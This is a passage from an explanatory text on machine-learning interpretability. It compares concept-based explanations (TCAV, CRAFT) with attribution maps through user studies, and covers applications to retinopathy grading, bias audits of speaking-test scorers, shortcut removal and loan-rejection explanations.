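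Kim and colleagues then recruited 50 people online and showed them attribution maps, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, for the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were.

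People identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one type of map led people to the correct answer, the other type did not.

The result is a serious warning about reading maps by eye, but it doesn't show that people learn more from TCAV, because nobody in the study saw TCAV scores. People could have read the answer directly from two bars labelled "image" and "caption", but with a map they have to add up brightness over two areas of very different size. Having a computer do that addition would have tested the maps separately from people's ability to read them. The study also covered only two types of map.

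The ground truth is more certain for some networks than for others. With 100% noise, the captions carried no information, so a network had no reason to use them. With 0% noise, high accuracy without captions shows that the network could recognise a cab from the image alone, but it may still have relied on the caption when there was one. People who saw that network's maps rated the caption as more important for cabs, and they may have been partly right.

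### Both kinds of explanation in one task

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave people TCAV scores. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some classifiers were normal. Others had learned a planted shortcut so strongly that adding it to a picture of another breed changed the prediction to the breed associated with the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

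Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might use a shortcut and did not warn the other. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
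|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier, and only after a warning. This is the best direct evidence for TCAV over attribution maps, but it is not overwhelming. After a warning, the medians for the normal and faulty classifiers differed by one point with both TCAV and SmoothGrad. TCAV users were more willing to reject the faulty classifier but also less willing to recommend the normal one.

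Measurements without human participants help to explain the result. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, some of which had a hospital tag. Attribution maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. TCAV gave fewer such false alarms. Neither method reliably detected a blurred background used as a shortcut.

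If nobody thought to test the tag as a concept, the TCAV scores for the other concepts looked the same in normal and faulty networks. Attribution doesn't require anyone to name the tag, but the maps showed little unless the analyst looked at X-rays that contained it. Attribution is therefore better at finding unsuspected shortcuts only when the analyst explains inputs that contain them. The suspicious word in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example was common, so it was easy to find.

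### Predicting what a network will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a network's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,150 people and six attribution methods. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

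In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that untrained people cannot easily tell apart. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox.

*CRAFT* (2022) later applied the same test to two concept-based methods, ACE and a method also called CRAFT. The latter finds concepts automatically, varies the strength of each to measure how much the output changes, and draws a separate attribution map for each concept. Its measure of importance includes a concept's interactions with other concepts.

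| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The best explanation in the first two tasks combined concepts with attribution maps. By the last session with huskies and wolves, people who had trained with it predicted 96% of the network's answers, compared with 84% for Grad-CAM and 63% for people without explanations. The specific method mattered more than whether it used concepts or maps. CRAFT's concepts alone scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM, but much higher than ACE's concepts. The attribution scores come from the original study, so some of the small differences may be due to differences between the groups of participants.

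No explanation helped with the two fox species. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which regions of an image a network uses but not what it detects there, which is a problem if both species have similar ears and snouts. In their data, maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If this were the whole reason, concept-based explanations should have helped, since they are meant to show what the network detects, but all three versions also scored below 1.

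Concept-based explanations have also helped people less than a much simpler alternative. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify the attributes that a network relied on, using artificial pictures for which the answer was known. People who only looked at various pictures alongside the network's predictions did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. A study that compares explanations only with each other can therefore fail to show that none of them is more useful than a simpler method.

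Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with 125 participants, who marked the concepts they could see in a picture. The explanations then scored each of four scene classes with a weighted sum of those concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct class scored highest | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
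| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example pictures | n/a | 60% (people's own guesses) | 12 seconds |

The researchers used only pictures for which marking the concepts perfectly would have led to the network's answer, so every wrong class in the first three rows came from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. This problem affects explanations that ask readers to find concepts in a picture, which TCAV does not do. Readers may still struggle with a long list of TCAV scores. When participants chose how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% wanted 64.

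### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

In Colin and colleagues' study, the attribution methods that scored best for faithfulness were not the most useful to people. But those methods also produced maps that looked different, so it is hard to tell whether faithfulness made no difference or something else hid its effect.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the faithfulness of the explanations. They simulated a classifier of line graphs whose decisions depended on a known part of each graph. They added highlighting, designed to look like feature attribution, that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of overlap. Participants practised on 20 graphs, seeing the classifier's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

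Predictions were worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements in faithfulness may therefore make little difference to readers, although the study doesn't show where the threshold lies.

Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was perfect. Since users rarely know whether an explanation is faithful, asking them if it helped is a poor substitute for testing what they learned.

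Part of the problem may be the way explanations are presented. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, including heatmaps and lists of concepts with importance bars. The static list, which crossed out concepts missing from the picture, confused 16 of them. Six people cleared up their confusion by editing the bird, such as changing its wing colour, and watching the bars change. Eighteen liked being able to point at part of an explanation and see labels connecting regions of the picture with names. The study compared static with interactive versions, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps or concepts work better. But like the CRAFT results, it suggests that people benefit from seeing both where a concept is in the picture and what it is called.

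### Grading eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades it from photographs of the retina, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). They wanted to know whether the network used the same signs as doctors for each grade. TCAV was suitable because the question was about whole classes.

For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high for grade 1, the mild form. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

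A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that more of the sign raises the grade 1 score. By itself, this would make the network more likely to answer "grade 1", so the TCAV score explains the errors less directly than it seems to. To explain why the network answers "grade 2" instead, an analyst would have to test whether the sign raises the grade 2 score by more, which only requires computing the conceptual sensitivity of the difference between the two scores.

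TCAV therefore answered the original question and suggested a plausible cause of the errors. Kim and colleagues did not report retraining the network to see whether the errors went away. Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma results also show that medically sensible scores can come from poor CAVs. A doctor who doubted the network's grade for one patient would also need a local explanation.

### Marking speaking tests

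Immigration authorities and employers use tests of spoken English, and software increasingly marks them. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) investigates whether a speaker's first language, gender or age influenced the marks from two such systems. One uses the language model BERT to mark a transcript. The other, based on the speech model Whisper, also uses the recording. The question was about groups of speakers, so an average over speakers was the right scope.

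For each attribute, the researchers first checked whether a linear classifier could recover it from a layer's activations. They then measured whether the mark rose in the direction of the CAV, using 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient. A value of 1 means the attribute has no effect on the mark, a value below 1 means it raises the mark, and a value above 1 means it lowers the mark.

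In one Whisper layer, the classifier predicted gender with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% to 57% in the BERT layers. But gender had almost no effect on the mark in that layer, at 1.02. Labroo and colleagues conclude that a network can encode an attribute without using it. The size of the contrast is less certain, because they report accuracy on the training set of 1,657 speakers and the Whisper layer has 2,048 activations. Overfitting may therefore account for some of the apparent encoding.

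The clearest effect was for Dutch speakers in BERT's later layer, with a value of 0.52. Human examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks, by 0.82 points on a six-point scale, so the system may simply have recognised better English. In the same layer, being female appeared to lower the mark slightly (−0.11), although examiners gave women and men the same average mark. This is very weak evidence of bias, because the gender classifier was only 52% accurate there, and two random directions in a layer with 20 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.22 in size, twice the apparent effect.

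Most CAVs for first languages were unusable at three of the four layers tested, so the researchers followed only Dutch and Gujarati across both systems. Sparse autoencoders made the attributes easier to recover but weakened the measured effects. For Dutch in BERT's later layer, the value rose from 0.52 to 0.92.

The audit could therefore identify attributes worth investigating, but it could not show that the systems were unbiased, especially for speakers of languages without a usable CAV. A more direct test would compare the marks the systems gave to speakers from different groups whom human examiners had rated equally.

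### Removing shortcuts

To repair a network that relies on a shortcut, an engineer needs to know which images contain the shortcut (a local question) and how the network represents it across all of them (a global question). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for answering both questions on nine biased classifiers. For example, one classifier judged whether people were smiling by the strength of a watermark, and another detected cancer by the colour tint of images from a particular hospital.

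They compared five repairs:

- P-ClArC computes a CAV for the shortcut and removes differences along it from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the shortcut's CAV.
- CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer but not the correct answer, and adds them to the training data.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which the shortcut is no longer informative.
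- Group DRO retrains the whole network with priority for the groups of images on which it does worst.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem, because the shortcut works for most images. Delzer and Bender therefore calculated accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, and averaged the four results. The table shows the mean of these averages over the nine classifiers.

| Repair | Average group accuracy | Classifiers improved |
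|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | n/a |
| DFR | 68.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 9 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 8 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 8 of 9 |

Both CAV-based repairs did better on average than DFR and Group DRO, which use no explanations. CFKD did best, but it had the advantage of a second classifier, trained on unbiased data, that judged the altered images in place of a human expert.

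The other four repairs need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. The figures above assume perfect labels, which engineers rarely have, so Delzer and Bender also tried to generate labels with SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine classifiers. In one set of smile pictures, only 20% of the images it placed in a rare group belonged there. With the cancer images, it picked out a black bar in a few pictures instead of the colour tint. The bar may have been a second shortcut, so attribution can still reveal something that nobody planted or suspected.

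Exceptions to the shortcut were also sometimes too rare for settings to be chosen reliably. For eight of the classifiers, the smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. In one classifier of hair colour, P-ClArC worked best at layer 1 on the validation images but at layer 6 on the test images. CAVs can therefore help remove a shortcut once an engineer has found it, which is often the harder part, and labelled enough examples.

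### Explaining a rejected loan

Feature attribution is the natural choice for explaining a loan rejection. The applicant wants to know about one decision, so the explanation has to be local. The inputs are usually quantities with familiar names, such as income and debt, so there is little need to define concepts by examples.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. A lender can't just tell them that their score was too low. For scoring systems, the official commentary lets lenders find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified or for all applicants.

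The choice of baseline can change the main reason given for a lender's decision. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for payment history and 10 for savings. If people who only just qualified average 60 and 25, the larger shortfall is in payment history (20 points, against 15 for savings). If all applicants average 70 and 50, the larger shortfall is in savings (40 points, against 30 for payment history). Both answers are correct for their baseline, so a lender should choose one baseline in advance and use it for every applicant.

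Applicants will probably also read the reasons as advice. This is another reason for lenders to prefer monotonic models, where an applicant told "savings too low" cannot hurt their application by saving more, though they still would not know how much more they need to save.

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving someone a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that it could be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A lender can find this by rerunning the model with the changed data, without computing attribution scores.
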